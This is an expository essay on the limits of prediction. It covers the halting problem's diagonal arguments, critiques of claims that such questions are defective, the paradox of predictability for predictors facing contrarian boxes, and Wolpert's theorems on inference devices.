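Theorists sometimes imagine giving a program an *oracle*, a device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. A predictor with a halting oracle could correctly predict every ordinary agent. It would use the oracle to check whether the agent stops, and run the agent only if it does.

The problem comes back if the agents have the oracle too. A contrarian can then run the predictor, consult the oracle whenever the predictor would, and give the opposite answer. Arora and Barak explain that their diagonal arguments rely on just two facts: every program can be written as text, and one program can run another from its text without much extra time or memory. Both facts remain true if every program has the same oracle. A stronger oracle could tell which programs with a halting oracle stop, but the problem would return if the agents had that oracle as well.

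*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) discusses this problem for the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ, just as A is right if the answers match and B is right if they differ. If each player is a program with the other's source code, giving them a halting oracle doesn't allow both to predict each other, because a player with the oracle can predict any ordinary program but can't in general predict another program with the same oracle.

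All these arguments assume that the agent can run the predictor or find out its prediction some other way, which may not be true of a physical predictor.

### What follows for Q and R

The halting problem shows that questions like Q are undecidable in general, but not that Q lacks a true answer for any particular pair of agents. The diagonal proof depends on there being a true answer, because P is wrong about C only if C prints a word that differs from P's prediction.

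*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett's description of undecidable systems, in which some aspects of long-term behaviour, "though determined, are unpredictable even from total knowledge of the initial condition". But "unpredictable" here can only mean that no single method predicts the behaviour from every starting point.

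The halting problem doesn't explain why one of A and B must be wrong when both answer. Suppose that A immediately prints "yes", and B runs A and prints the opposite. B is easy to predict, since anyone who reads the two programs can see that it will print "no". A is still wrong, because B's answer depends on A's.

A machine playing a game can easily predict an opponent that always makes the same move, but it cannot perfectly predict one that reverses whatever the machine does. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game. This is right for the second kind of opponent but too strong as a general rule.

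### Are most agents easy to predict?

A common reply is that the halting problem is about the worst case, and that most programs are easy to predict. A theorem in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) seems to support this. It applies to Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. As the number of internal states grows, the share of programs for which one can settle whether they halt by running them for as many steps as they have states approaches 100 percent.

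The method works because nearly all of these programs quickly run off the left end of the tape. Until a randomly chosen program repeats a state, each move is equally likely to be left or right. A random walk that starts at the left end eventually steps past it with probability 1, and if the program has enough states, this usually happens before any state repeats.

The proof fails if the tape has no ends. In that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee an easy answer for only about 13.5 percent of programs, those with no instruction to halt. They also point out that if every text counted as a C++ program, almost all programs would be trivial because they would contain syntax errors.

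*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) introduces the term "almost decidable" for sets whose undecidable part makes up a vanishing share of all cases. Whether halting is almost decidable depends on how we list programs. On some lists, every possible behaviour accounts for at least a fixed share of the programs, however far down the list we go. On these lists, any method for predicting halting fails on more than some fixed fraction of the programs.

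People don't choose agents at random. Programmers usually want their programs to stop, and tools such as Microsoft's T2 can prove automatically that certain Windows driver routines always do. A programmer can write an agent simply so that others can predict it, or defeat a known predictor by copying it into the agent and adding a few lines.

The reply is therefore good when B's answer doesn't depend on A's, or when B's programmer has made B easy to predict. It is less reassuring for the original example. B's programmer may only want B to answer R correctly, with no wish to defeat A. But if B does this by working out A's answer, it prints the opposite of that answer, which makes it a contrarian.

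## Is a question defective if the one asked cannot answer it correctly?

When B works out A's answer and prints the opposite, A is wrong whichever word it prints. Many people feel that this is unfair to A and that the fault must lie in the question. The shortest example needs only one agent. In 2004 Daryl McCullough posted it to sci.lang, a Usenet discussion group on linguistics, as the "Gotcha" paradox. Somebody asks Jack:

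> Will Jack's answer to this question be no?

If Jack says yes, his answer isn't no, so he is wrong. If he says no, he denies that his answer is no, so he is wrong again. McCullough compared this with Turing's proof and with Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete, since both proofs seem to use self-reference "to force someone to make a mistake".

Anyone else who hears Jack's reply can answer the question correctly. The right answer is no if Jack said yes or kept quiet, and yes if he said no. So the question has a true answer in every case, and Jack is the only person who can't give it.

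In the forum thread where Olcott quotes McCullough, one critic argued that Jack's "no" would be correct because his answer was in fact no. But in reply to this question, "no" means that Jack's answer will *not* be no, and that is false.

### Should we blame the question?

Under Olcott's rule, this question is incorrect when we put it to Jack, even though everybody else can answer it. If program D does the opposite of whatever tester H reports about it, the rule also makes "Does D halt?" an incorrect question for H. On another forum, Olcott compares this with asking somebody "What time is it (yes or no)?" We would reject that question rather than blame the person, so by this comparison we should not blame the program either.

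The comparison fails because nobody can correctly answer the question about the time with a yes or a no, whereas everybody except Jack can correctly answer the question about Jack.

Olcott also appeals to linguistics, where the meaning of a question can depend on who is asked. "What is your name?" is such a question, because "your" refers to whoever is asked. But "Will Jack's answer to this question be no?" is about Jack whoever we ask, so Jack and Jill get the same question and differ only in whether they can answer it truthfully. Replacing "Jack's" with "your" would keep the meaning when we ask Jack, but would make the question about Jill when we ask her.

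Calling a question "incorrect for Jack" is harmless if it only means that Jack can't answer it correctly. But it doesn't follow that undecidable problems are invalid, as Olcott concludes. If we excuse H from judging D because H can't get it right, we have admitted that H isn't right about every program, and that is the whole theorem. Another participant made the same point to Olcott, replying that we should conclude that H is impossible.

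### Does the halting specification contradict itself?

Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has made a more careful case. Hehner (2014), in *Halting Problem*, reduces the standard diagonal proof to two short definitions:

```
halts:  true if twist stops, false if it doesn't
twist:  if halts is true, run twist again
        otherwise, stop
```

`halts` should be easy to program, because it has to return either "true" or "false". But whichever it returns, `twist` does the opposite, like Strachey's routine. Hehner concludes that even a magical oracle couldn't return the right value, so the difficulty doesn't come from the limits of computers. He thinks the description of what `halts` should return contradicts itself. It therefore doesn't define a function, so there is no function to call uncomputable.

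Hehner (2020), in *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing*, traces the contradiction to a pair of sentences like those on the postcard. His two equations for these sentences also describe an A that copies and a B that reverses. He also gives a version in which a program prints "B" if it is going to print "A", and otherwise prints "A". Such a program always stops, so his argument, if it works, also applies to questions about what an agent will print.

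Stoddart (2017), in *The Halting Paradox*, supports Hehner with an example of only three programs. One stops at once, one loops forever, and the third is `twist`. In a table of verdicts, "stops" is correct for the first and "loops" for the second, but any entry for `twist` is wrong. Stoddart concludes that neither `twist` nor the halting test exists, even as a "conceptual object".

The gap in the argument is that `twist` isn't a program until somebody has written `halts`. There are two ways to write it, and they give two different programs:

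| What `halts` returns | What `twist` does | Does `twist` stop? |
|---|---|---|
| true | runs forever | no |
| false | stops | yes |

Each row has a definite answer, but `halts` gets it wrong. As the computer scientist Robert Dewar points out in a Usenet post, for any single program, some trivial program gives the right answer. In each row, that trivial program is the version of `halts` that we didn't use.

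Hehner (2014) anticipates this reply in *Observations on the Halting Problem*, saying that for a programmer "the meaning of a call is always given by its specification". On this view, we know what `twist` means before anyone has written `halts`, because we know what `halts` is supposed to do. This is a good rule for using other people's code, which programmers rarely have time to read, but it is safe only if the code meets its specification. A computer runs the code, so even if `halts` is faulty, `twist` still either stops or runs forever.

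In a related criticism, Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010) found in *Halting Still Standing* that Hehner had tacitly assumed that the equation defining his contradictory specification has a solution. Some equations have none, such as *x* = *x* + 1. A computer can still carry out a program's instruction to add 1 to *x*. Stoddart (2017) summarises their point in *Halting misconceived?* by saying that code always has a meaning, even though an equation may have no solution.

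Stoddart replies that once we assume somebody has written a correct halting test, the definition of `twist` has no solution, and that this is enough for a contradiction. He is right, but the contradiction only forces us to give up the assumption that a correct test exists, not the fact that each actual program either stops or doesn't.

Hehner was the only referee of the Dutch paper and recommended it for publication. When Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, attacked Hehner's work on his blog in 2013, Hehner replied that the Dutch authors had made valid points but hadn't invalidated his own paper. In *Eric Hehner Replies*, Shallit (2013) complained that Hehner had never said which line of the textbook proof was wrong.

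Hehner comes closest when he claims that the proof never really uses the assumption that `halts` is a program. But the proof does use that assumption when `twist` runs `halts`. If `halts` is just a list of true verdicts that no program can produce, `twist` can't run it, and nobody has described a program that the list gets wrong.

Hehner also parodies the proof with a meaningless word, "calumate". He supposes that one program calumates and another doesn't, and the usual reasoning then "proves" that no program can tell which programs calumate. Hehner thinks that a proof that works for a meaningless word must be suspect. A conference referee, whose report appears in Hehner (2013), *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem*, replied that this doesn't damage the argument, because it works for almost any property, which is Rice's theorem. Hehner treats the word as if it had a meaning when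 he supposes that some programs calumate and others don't. The proof needs only that supposition and the condition that calumating depends on what a program does.

He also doubts that "never stops" means very much, because nobody can observe it. A company that guarantees its software always stops can tell every customer who complains to wait longer. But we can prove, by counting steps, that A and B never answer when they run each other. The doubt also doesn't apply to the program that prints "A" or "B", because that program always stops.

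Stoddart accepts that one of Turing's examples is well defined but uncomputable, which causes trouble for his own position. The example is the sequence made by reversing each digit that Turing's copying machine was supposed to copy from the list of machines that print digits forever. This sequence is well defined only if there is a fact about which machines belong on the list. For any program M, we can build a machine that runs M and, if M stops, prints zeros forever. This machine belongs on the list exactly when M stops. So if Turing's sequence is well defined, there is also a fact about whether any given program M stops.

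Stoddart also wrote a working test for his three programs. It correctly reports that `twist` doesn't stop, except when `twist` itself calls the test. The test then prints an error message instead of giving an answer, so `twist` has nothing to reverse. Stoddart takes this to show that the test can compute the result but can't always communicate it.

But the test has to check which program called it, so its answer doesn't depend only on the text it is testing. Somebody could write a new `twist` containing a copy of the test with this check removed. The copy would give an answer, and the new `twist` would do the opposite. Stoddart's test doesn't have to cover this program because it isn't one of the three, but a test for all programs would.

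### Would it help to ask a different machine?

Hehner has since narrowed his claim. On his web page *The Halting Problem*, he explains that in his recent papers the contradiction arises only if a program has to judge all programs in its own language. A program in another language might succeed.

Hehner (2016), in *a Tale of Two Turing Machines*, illustrates this with two identical computers in opposite corners of a room. One, called Red, sits by a red wall, and the other, called Blue, sits by a blue wall. They hold the same programs but are not connected, so no program on Red can call a program on Blue and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Hehner suggests that a program on Blue, called *Redhalts*, might therefore be able to tell which programs stop on Red.

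Red has an identical copy of *Redhalts*, and Hehner agrees that this copy can't be right about every program on Red. He explains the difference by saying that identical programs don't always answer the same question. For example, a program that prints "yes" correctly answers "Am I the Red machine?" on Red but not on Blue.

But a program on Red doesn't need to call Blue, because it can run Red's own copy of *Redhalts*. Suppose it runs the copy on its own text and then does the opposite of what the copy reports. Hehner himself says that the two machines behave identically, so the *Redhalts* on Blue, given the same text, gives the same wrong answer. The question "Does this program stop on Red?" means the same thing on both machines, unlike "Am I the Red machine?", which changes meaning between them because it contains the word "I".

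In his 2020 paper, Hehner discusses a version of this objection, which he says computer scientists accept almost unanimously. If a Python program could judge every Pascal program, we could translate the Python program into Pascal, and a contrarian could use the translation. Hehner replies that a translation can't always preserve both what a program prints and whether it is right. He gives the example of the question "Is this question in French?" Its correct answer changes from no to yes when somebody translates it into French. So he thinks the Python program might be right about a contrarian even if its Pascal translation is wrong.

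However, a contrarian only needs the translation to print the same word as the original, even if the translation isn't right. If the words match, the contrarian also does the opposite of what the original prints, so the original is wrong.

Hehner points out that a program's output might depend on the language it is written in or the computer it runs on. In that case, the language or location is another input, which the contrarian can supply by simulating Python or by giving the copy Blue as its location. Likewise, moving A to another computer won't help it against a B that has A's text and works out what A will answer there.

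### Questions about being correct

Hehner has another example with the two machines, which looks like a clear case of a question that one of them can answer and the other can't:

> Can the Red machine correctly answer "no" to this question?

If Red prints "yes", its answer means that "no" would be correct, so "yes" is wrong. If Red prints "no", its answer means that it can't correctly print "no". Hehner concludes that Red has no correct answer, and that Blue can therefore correctly print "no". He gives the same example with two people, Carol and Dave. Olcott uses it with Jack, and considers the word "correctly" an improvement on McCullough's question.

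But the word "correctly" creates a problem for Blue. Suppose Blue is right and the true answer is no. Red can then correctly answer "no" by running its program that prints "no", so the true answer is yes. But if the true answer is yes, then "no" is false, so Red can't correctly answer "no", and the true answer is no again.

We can write this as an equation. Let *t* be 1 if Red can correctly answer "no", and 0 otherwise. Since Red is able to print "no", it can do so correctly exactly when *t* is 0. So

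*t* = not-*t*,

which is the equation for the liar sentence. It doesn't mention who is answering, so Blue is no better off than Red. Blue would be right only if Red were unable to print "no" at all.

If Hehner replied that "no" is true when Blue prints it and not true when Red does, he would need a theory of truth that explains the difference, because both would be giving the same answer to the same question about the same machine. He doesn't offer such a theory.

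Another of his examples shows why he would need it. He asks whether *anyone* can correctly answer "no" to the question, and argues that the correct answer is no but that nobody can correctly say so. He then notices that he has just said so himself, so he excludes himself from the people who might answer. But excluding himself doesn't affect whether what he said was true.

The question "Will Red print no?" doesn't have this problem:

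| What Red does when asked | True answer | Could Blue give it? |
|---|---|---|
| prints "yes" | no | yes |
| prints "no" | yes | yes |
| prints nothing | no | yes |

Red is wrong if it answers, but Blue can always be right, because what Red prints doesn't depend on whether its answer is correct. We can call this question a *behaviour question*, since it asks what a program will do. A *correctness question* asks whether an answer is or would be right. The truth of an answer to a correctness question may depend on itself, and the programs may not be enough to settle it.

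Q and R are behaviour questions, and so is the question of whether a program halts. To see how much this matters, suppose we instead asked the agents correctness questions. We ask A whether B will answer B's question correctly, and B whether A will answer A's question correctly.

Suppose A prints "yes" and B prints "no". A's "yes" is right exactly when B's "no" is right, and B's "no" is right exactly when A's "yes" is wrong. So A is right exactly when A is wrong, which is impossible. If both print "yes", each is right exactly when the other is, but nothing determines whether they are both right or both wrong. In both cases we know what each program prints and still can't say who is right. With Q and R, once we know what A and B print, we can always look up who is right in a table.

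### Gods who can't make mistakes

Jack and A can both give a false answer. A well-known puzzle, published by the logician George Boolos in 1996 as "The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever", shows what happens if we don't allow this. There are three gods: True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random does one or the other by chance. You have to find out which god is which by asking three yes/no questions, each addressed to one god. The gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja", and you don't know which word means yes and which means no.

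If "ja" means no, the question "Are you going to answer 'ja' to this question?" makes True's head explode, because either answer would be a lie. Rabern and Rabern add that if "ja" means yes, False's head explodes instead, because either answer would be true. Since you don't know what "ja" means, it's more useful to ask a god whether it will reply with its own word for no. Only True is unable to answer that. False can give either answer, since both are lies. Random can also answer, because in Rabern and Rabern's version it picks its word by tossing a coin.

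The heads explode because True and False are specifications, not programs, and for some questions no answer meets the specification.

An exploding head also gives you information. There are six ways to assign the three names to the gods. If each question has only two possible outcomes, two questions can separate at most four cases, so you would need a third question. If an explosion is also a possible outcome, two questions could separate up to nine.

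Rabern and Rabern first show how to use the extra outcome in an easier puzzle. Three gods, Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus, all tell the truth and speak English. You ask one of them, in effect, "Is at least one of these true: (1) your neighbour is Eurus; (2) your neighbour is Zephyr and you will answer no to this question?"

| Who the neighbour is | What the god has to consider | What happens |
|---|---|---|
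| Eurus | The first part is true, whatever the god answers | It says yes |
| Aeolus | Both parts are false, whatever the god answers | It says no |
| Zephyr | Only "Will you answer no to this question?" is left | Its head explodes |

So one question identifies the neighbour, and you can then ask the neighbour about the third god. If the neighbour is Eurus, for example, you can ask whether the third god is Zephyr, and the answer identifies both remaining gods.

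Rabern and Rabern call this a "tempered liar". It becomes a liar sentence only if the neighbour is Zephyr, and, as in Kripke's Watergate example, the wording alone doesn't show whether that happens. To use the tempered liar on Boolos's gods, they put it inside another question, roughly "If I asked you this, would you say 'ja'?" False would lie about the lie it would tell, so its reply is as useful as True's. This method solves the original puzzle in two questions.

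The trick depends on an explosion having only one possible cause. In 2010 Gabriel Uzquiano changed the puzzle so that gods who can't answer stay silent, and Random also stays silent a third of the time. Wheeler and Barahona proved that two questions are not enough to solve this version.

The first god you ask might be Random, who might say "da", say "ja" or stay silent, so no outcome rules out the two arrangements in which that god is Random. The other four arrangements are spread over three outcomes, so at least one outcome is compatible with two or more of them. If that outcome occurs, at least four arrangements are left, and a second question with three outcomes can't separate them.

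We have the same difficulty with a program that hasn't answered, since it may be stuck in a loop with another agent, stuck for some other reason, or just slow.

Two other proposals get rid of the third outcome. *The hardest logic puzzle ever becomes even tougher* (2012) suggests a rule that gods say "no" when they can't answer. This works like the default answers we gave A and B, and has the same drawback. If you ask True whether it will use its word for no, it now gives a false answer by saying no.

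Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga would instead restrict the questions, in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in Its Purest Form* (2018). They argue that Boolos's rules oblige every god to answer, so you may ask a god only "admissible" questions, which are exactly those it will answer with "da" or "ja". Asking a god whether it will use its word for no is admissible for False but not for True. You can't open with this question because you don't yet know which god you are talking to, but you may be able to ask it later. Since each admissible question has only two outcomes, you need at least three to be certain of solving the puzzle.

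### Applying these rules to Q and R

Olcott's rule and the admissibility rule can both be applied to Q. Olcott would reject Q if no program in A's place could answer it correctly. Under the other rule, we would reject Q if A, as written, never answers it. These are different tests, as four pairs of programs show:

| A's program | B's program | True answer to Q | Could another program in A's place be right? | Is Q admissible for A? |
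|---|---|---|---|---|
| prints "yes" | prints "yes" | yes | yes | yes |
| prints "yes" | runs A and reverses | no | no | yes |
| runs B and copies | runs A and reverses | no | no | no |
| runs B and copies | runs forever, ignoring A | no | yes | no |

Q has a true answer in every row, including the ones where a rule rejects it. In the second row, Olcott's rule rejects Q but not R, because B answers R correctly. If B instead prints its answer immediately and A runs B and copies that answer, the rule accepts Q and rejects R. So whether a question passes depends on which agent waits for the other, which we can't tell from the question's wording.

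An admissible question also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The gods' natures determine whether their answers are true, but a program can print the wrong word. In the first row, both questions are admissible, but B is wrong about R.

A ban on such questions would also be hard to enforce. To check whether a question is admissible for a program, we have to determine whether the program will ever answer, and no total program can do this in every case. Olcott's rule has the same problem. Suppose B first runs some program M and, if M halts, works out A's answer and prints the opposite. If M never halts, B never answers, so a program in A's place could correctly print "no". If M halts, no program in A's place can be right. We would therefore have to determine whether M halts before deciding whether to reject Q.

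## Can a perfect predictor coexist with an agent that defies it?

A box has a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. Such a box is easy to build and involves no chance.

Suppose the world is deterministic, so the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one moment fix everything that happens afterwards. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the laws and the state, and could therefore calculate the entire future. If we ask this intellect which light will come on at noon and type its reply into the box, the reply will be wrong whichever colour it names, even though the intellect seemed to know everything it needed.

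Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. The box is a contrarian that receives a prediction rather than computing one itself. Its opponent may have unlimited computing power, so the limits of ordinary programs can't fully explain the paradox.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) traces the debate to the 1960s. From 1960 onwards Donald MacKay argued that even in a deterministic world people's choices stay "logically indeterminate" until they make them, because a forecast of someone's choice may stop being correct once that person believes it. In 1965 Michael Scriven described people who set out to falsify any prediction about themselves, and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. But the paradox doesn't depend on free will, because a computer can also falsify predictions about itself, as P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans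 pointed out in 1970. It only has to print 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

Rummens and Cuypers reduce it to two equations. Write *P* for the prediction and *A* for what the box does. The predictor's task is to make *P* = *A*, but the box makes *A* = not-*P*, so the predictor would need

*P* = not-*P*.

No prediction can be correct here, but the box still has a definite output. If the predictor writes 0 by default when it finds no solution, the box outputs 1. Everybody can foresee this, including the predictor, but the predictor can't use that knowledge to correct its prediction, because writing 1 would make the box output 0.

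### Sealed envelopes and source code

The predictor could write "0" where the box will read it and put a note saying "1" in a sealed envelope. The note would be right, because the box does the opposite of the prediction it reads. So the predictor can predict the box's output correctly, but showing the box that prediction would make the prediction false.

People can also be predictable as long as they don't hear the prediction. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a predictor who writes down that Jacob will vote for the Democrats and mails him the note. Jacob reads it only after voting, so he can't defy it.

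A prediction sealed in an envelope is less secure if the other agent can work out what it is. In Scriven's version of the paradox, the predictor doesn't announce its prediction, but the agent has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor. The agent therefore repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of what it predicts.

B can defy A's prediction even if A prints its answer on a screen that B can't see, because B has A's text and knows the question, so it can run A to find the answer. A could print "yes" and store the correct answer, "no", in its memory. But B's run of A also reproduces that memory, so a different B could reverse the stored answer instead of the printed one.

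To prevent B from working out its answer, A would need something B lacks, such as a secret number or so much computing time that B can't finish running A's program. The original example gives A neither. Still, B learns A's prediction only if it runs A's program or analyses the code.

Several of Scriven's critics, including David Lewis and Jane Richardson, thought the paradox was about who can calculate faster. This is a good point about Scriven's version, as the agents with unequal step limits showed. But calculating faster doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its answer by a fixed time, because the box can wait for the announcement.

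### Would it help to be outside the world?

Rummens and Cuypers think the trouble arises because the predictor is part of the world it predicts. An *external* predictor, a godlike observer outside the universe, could foresee everything in a deterministic world, but an *embedded* predictor can't always do so, because its prediction is a physical event with effects of its own.

They support this by counting equations. The world's initial state determines both the embedded prediction *P* and the action *A*, which gives two equations. An external observer adds a new unknown, its own prediction *P*\*, and a third equation, *P*\* = *A*, which it can always satisfy. An embedded predictor must satisfy *P* = *A* without a new unknown, so there are three equations in two unknowns, which may have no solution.

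*P* = *A* can also hold, and would hold automatically if the box did whatever it was told. Astronomers' calculations of Jupiter's position have a gravitational effect on the planet, but it is far too small to matter. A predictor inside the world can therefore do as well as one outside it, as long as its prediction doesn't affect the event.

Takács reports an objection by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers that an external observer must use some method to make its predictions. If a machine inside the universe could carry out the same method, somebody could use it to build a contrarian. The method would fail on that contrarian wherever the observer was.

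Rummens and Cuypers argued that nothing could defy an external observer in this way. Since the observer's prediction equals the action, an agent that reversed the prediction would have to satisfy *A* = not-*A*. This assumes that the observer is right. They specify the observer as "whatever predicts correctly", and Gijsbers asks for a method that meets this specification. By Turing's argument, no method that always gives an answer can meet it for every agent able to run that method.

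Gijsbers goes further and derives the paradox in general from Turing's theorem. That fits Scriven's version, where the agent runs the predictor, but not the box with the typed-in prediction, where nothing is hard to compute once we know the predictor's default. Takács also overstates the result by calling it a proof that no deterministic system "can ever be predicted", since a box that always turns on its red light is deterministic and anyone can predict it.

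### Is the predictor missing some information?

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) denies that determinism makes perfect predictors possible. A predictor needs to know the complete state of the world to calculate the future, and Ismael argues that nothing inside the world can know it.

In Newton's physics, you could list every object you have found and still not know whether there are others. An object missing from the list could exert a force that changes what happens next. Relativity adds another obstacle, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor must answer at 11:59. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes and twenty seconds to reach us, so light from a solar flare at 11:51 would arrive at about 11:59:20. The flare could affect the box before noon, but the predictor couldn't know about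 it when it answered.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that in other worlds nothing might be hidden from the predictor. He imagines a world like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, with clearly labelled edges. An inhabitant could explore the entire grid. Even in a Newtonian world, a predictor could guess that its list was complete and happen to be right. If missing knowledge were the only problem, a lucky guess should solve it, but the box would still falsify the prediction.

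A and B are an even simpler case. Their answers depend only on two program texts and two questions. A has all four, but it is still wrong if B works out A's answer and gives the opposite answer.

Ismael's other explanation does apply to A. A prediction that reaches the box helps cause what the box does, so the predictor must work out what it will predict before it can work out which light will come on. Ismael calls this an interference effect. The shortest example is to ask an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no", the question that trapped Jack. The box adds a delay and a physical cause between the answer and the event that makes it false.

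### Does the impossibility need an explanation?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think we can resolve the paradox without denying that perfect predictors are possible. They compare the paradox to saying, in effect, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this, you won't." The statement contradicts itself, so we don't need physics to see why it can't be true. The paradox doesn't depend on determinism either. A being that simply received information from the future would have the same problem if it told the box what it had learned.

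Dorst accepts that a correct announced prediction and a working box are logically incompatible, but would still prefer an explanation. He compares this to asking what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object. We learn more by finding out that neither can exist, since forces have no maximum size, than by just saying that they can't both exist.

He also asks us to imagine being the predictor. You know the laws of nature and the state of the world, and you calculate correctly. It seems strange that a box you haven't yet encountered could stop you from getting the right answer.

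Dorst's answer relies on *Humeanism*, the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that happens, including in the future. He likens them to a melody, which depends on all its notes and doesn't fully exist until somebody has played them. Your prediction and the box's response are among the events that the laws summarize. If you correctly calculate a prediction from the true state of the world and the box falsifies it, then the laws you used can't have been the right summary. On the rival view, the laws are already in place when you predict, so Dorst sees no reason why you couldn't have known them.

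Dorst concedes that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. The explanation also doesn't carry over to programs, because the "laws" of A's world are the rules for carrying out instructions, which are fixed before A starts. A can know them perfectly, and B's reversal doesn't change them.

A's calculation never finishes if the two agents run each other. A can stop early and guess, but then it hasn't derived its answer from the laws. Dorst considers predictors that can't compute the future, but only in worlds where the laws aren't computable, whereas here every step is easy to compute. Infinite speed wouldn't help either, because, as Rummens and Cuypers note, the successive predictions alternate between the two answers forever.

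The same reply works for one of Dorst's own examples. Avi has made a guess about the laws and past state of the world. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a box's behaviour and then type the result into that box. Dorst thinks that Avi should lose confidence in her guess when she hears of the plan. But she could conclude that Trey will make a mistake or never finish, because the world he has to simulate includes his own simulation. Her guess about the past can then be right, and no later event has to make it false.

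### Predicting yourself

Takács traces the paradox to self-prediction. She argues that once a prediction affects the agent, the predictor and the agent form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself. She adapts an example of MacKay's to show that this is impossible. In it, Peter's brain works as mechanically as a computer, and a machine with complete information about his brain displays what he will decide. Reading the display changes his brain, so the machine's information is out of date. The machine can make a new prediction that allows for this change, but reading that one changes his brain again.

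However, a change in Peter's brain needn't change his decision. He may read that he will choose tea, and choose tea. If he has two options, there are four ways he could respond to the display:

| Choice if the display says "tea" | Choice if it says "coffee" | Which prediction comes true? |
|---|---|---|
| tea | tea | "tea" |
| coffee | coffee | "coffee" |
| tea | coffee | either |
| coffee | tea | neither |

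A correct display is impossible only in the last row. If Peter's brain is deterministic, whether he will contradict the prediction is already settled, although Takács says he can always do so. Rummens and Cuypers are also too pessimistic when they call a solvable case exceptional. With *n* options there are *n*ⁿ possible ways of responding, and (*n* − 1)ⁿ of them make every prediction false. That is a quarter of them for two options, and the share never rises above about 37 percent.

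Some self-predictions can't be wrong. Ismael asks the oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". Either answer would be true if displayed, so the oracle can give either one. Ismael thinks our decisions are similar. On this view, we can't be wrong about what we are deciding, because our answer to that question is the decision.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert turned the paradox into a theorem that also covers observation, memory and control. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, introduced the idea of an inference device, and Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version. It starts with a set *U* of possible histories of the universe and defines three things:

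- A *device* consists of two functions on *U*. The *setup* *X*(*u*) is the way the device starts out in history *u*, including the question we ask it. The *conclusion* *Y*(*u*) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.
- A *fact to be inferred* is a function Γ on *U* with at least two values, such as the colour of a light at noon.
- A device *weakly infers* Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" The answer must be correct in every history with that setup.

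Wolpert gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | no | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?" because the device answers yes in history *a* and no in history *c*. Setup 2 occurs only in history *b*, where "no" correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?" So the device infers Γ. The definition counts correct answers as inference even if the device gets them right by accident, which makes the impossibility results stronger.

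By Wolpert's first theorem, every device fails to infer something. For the proof, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, *Y*. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" In every history with that setup, we would have

*Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*),

which is false for both 1 and −1. We can turn this into a question about lights by wiring the device so that "yes" turns on a red light and "no" turns on a green one. It then can't correctly answer "Will the green light come on?"

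The proof doesn't depend on how the device works, so it applies even in a finite universe and to a device with a halting oracle. It still holds if somebody programs the correct answer into the device, or if the device answers after the event. A second device might be able to infer what the first can't, but the two together also form a device, and there is something that this combined device can't infer.

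Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, though only "in a limited sense". Which fact a device cannot infer depends on the device, just as each total predictor has its own contrarian. Wolpert also proves that, under a mild condition, for any list of facts there is a possible device that infers all of them.

### Can two devices infer each other?

One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. According to Wolpert's second theorem, two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other.

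Suppose they could. The first device would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does the other say yes?", so that *Y*₁ = *Y*₂. The second would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does the other say no?", so that *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible.

These are Q and R. Wolpert also uses them in his illustration, with Bob and Alice in place of A and B. We ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes".

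If the devices aren't distinguishable, they may be able to infer each other. Suppose that these are the only possible histories:

| Question put to both devices | First device's answer | Second device's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the other say yes? | yes | yes |
| Does the other say yes? | no | no |
| Does the other say no? | yes | no |
| Does the other say no? | no | yes |

Both devices are right in every row, and each can correctly answer both questions about the other. They succeed because they always get the same question. If we could ask one the "yes" question and the other the "no" question, one of them would have to be wrong, by the parity rule.

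Whether Wolpert's theorem applies to A and B depends on how we describe them:

| Assumption | Do A and B meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each device answers in every history | Only if both programs always stop |
| Each device says yes in some history and no in another | Not in a single run, but they may if we vary the questions |
| Any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other | Yes, if a setup is just the question about the other agent and we can combine the questions freely |

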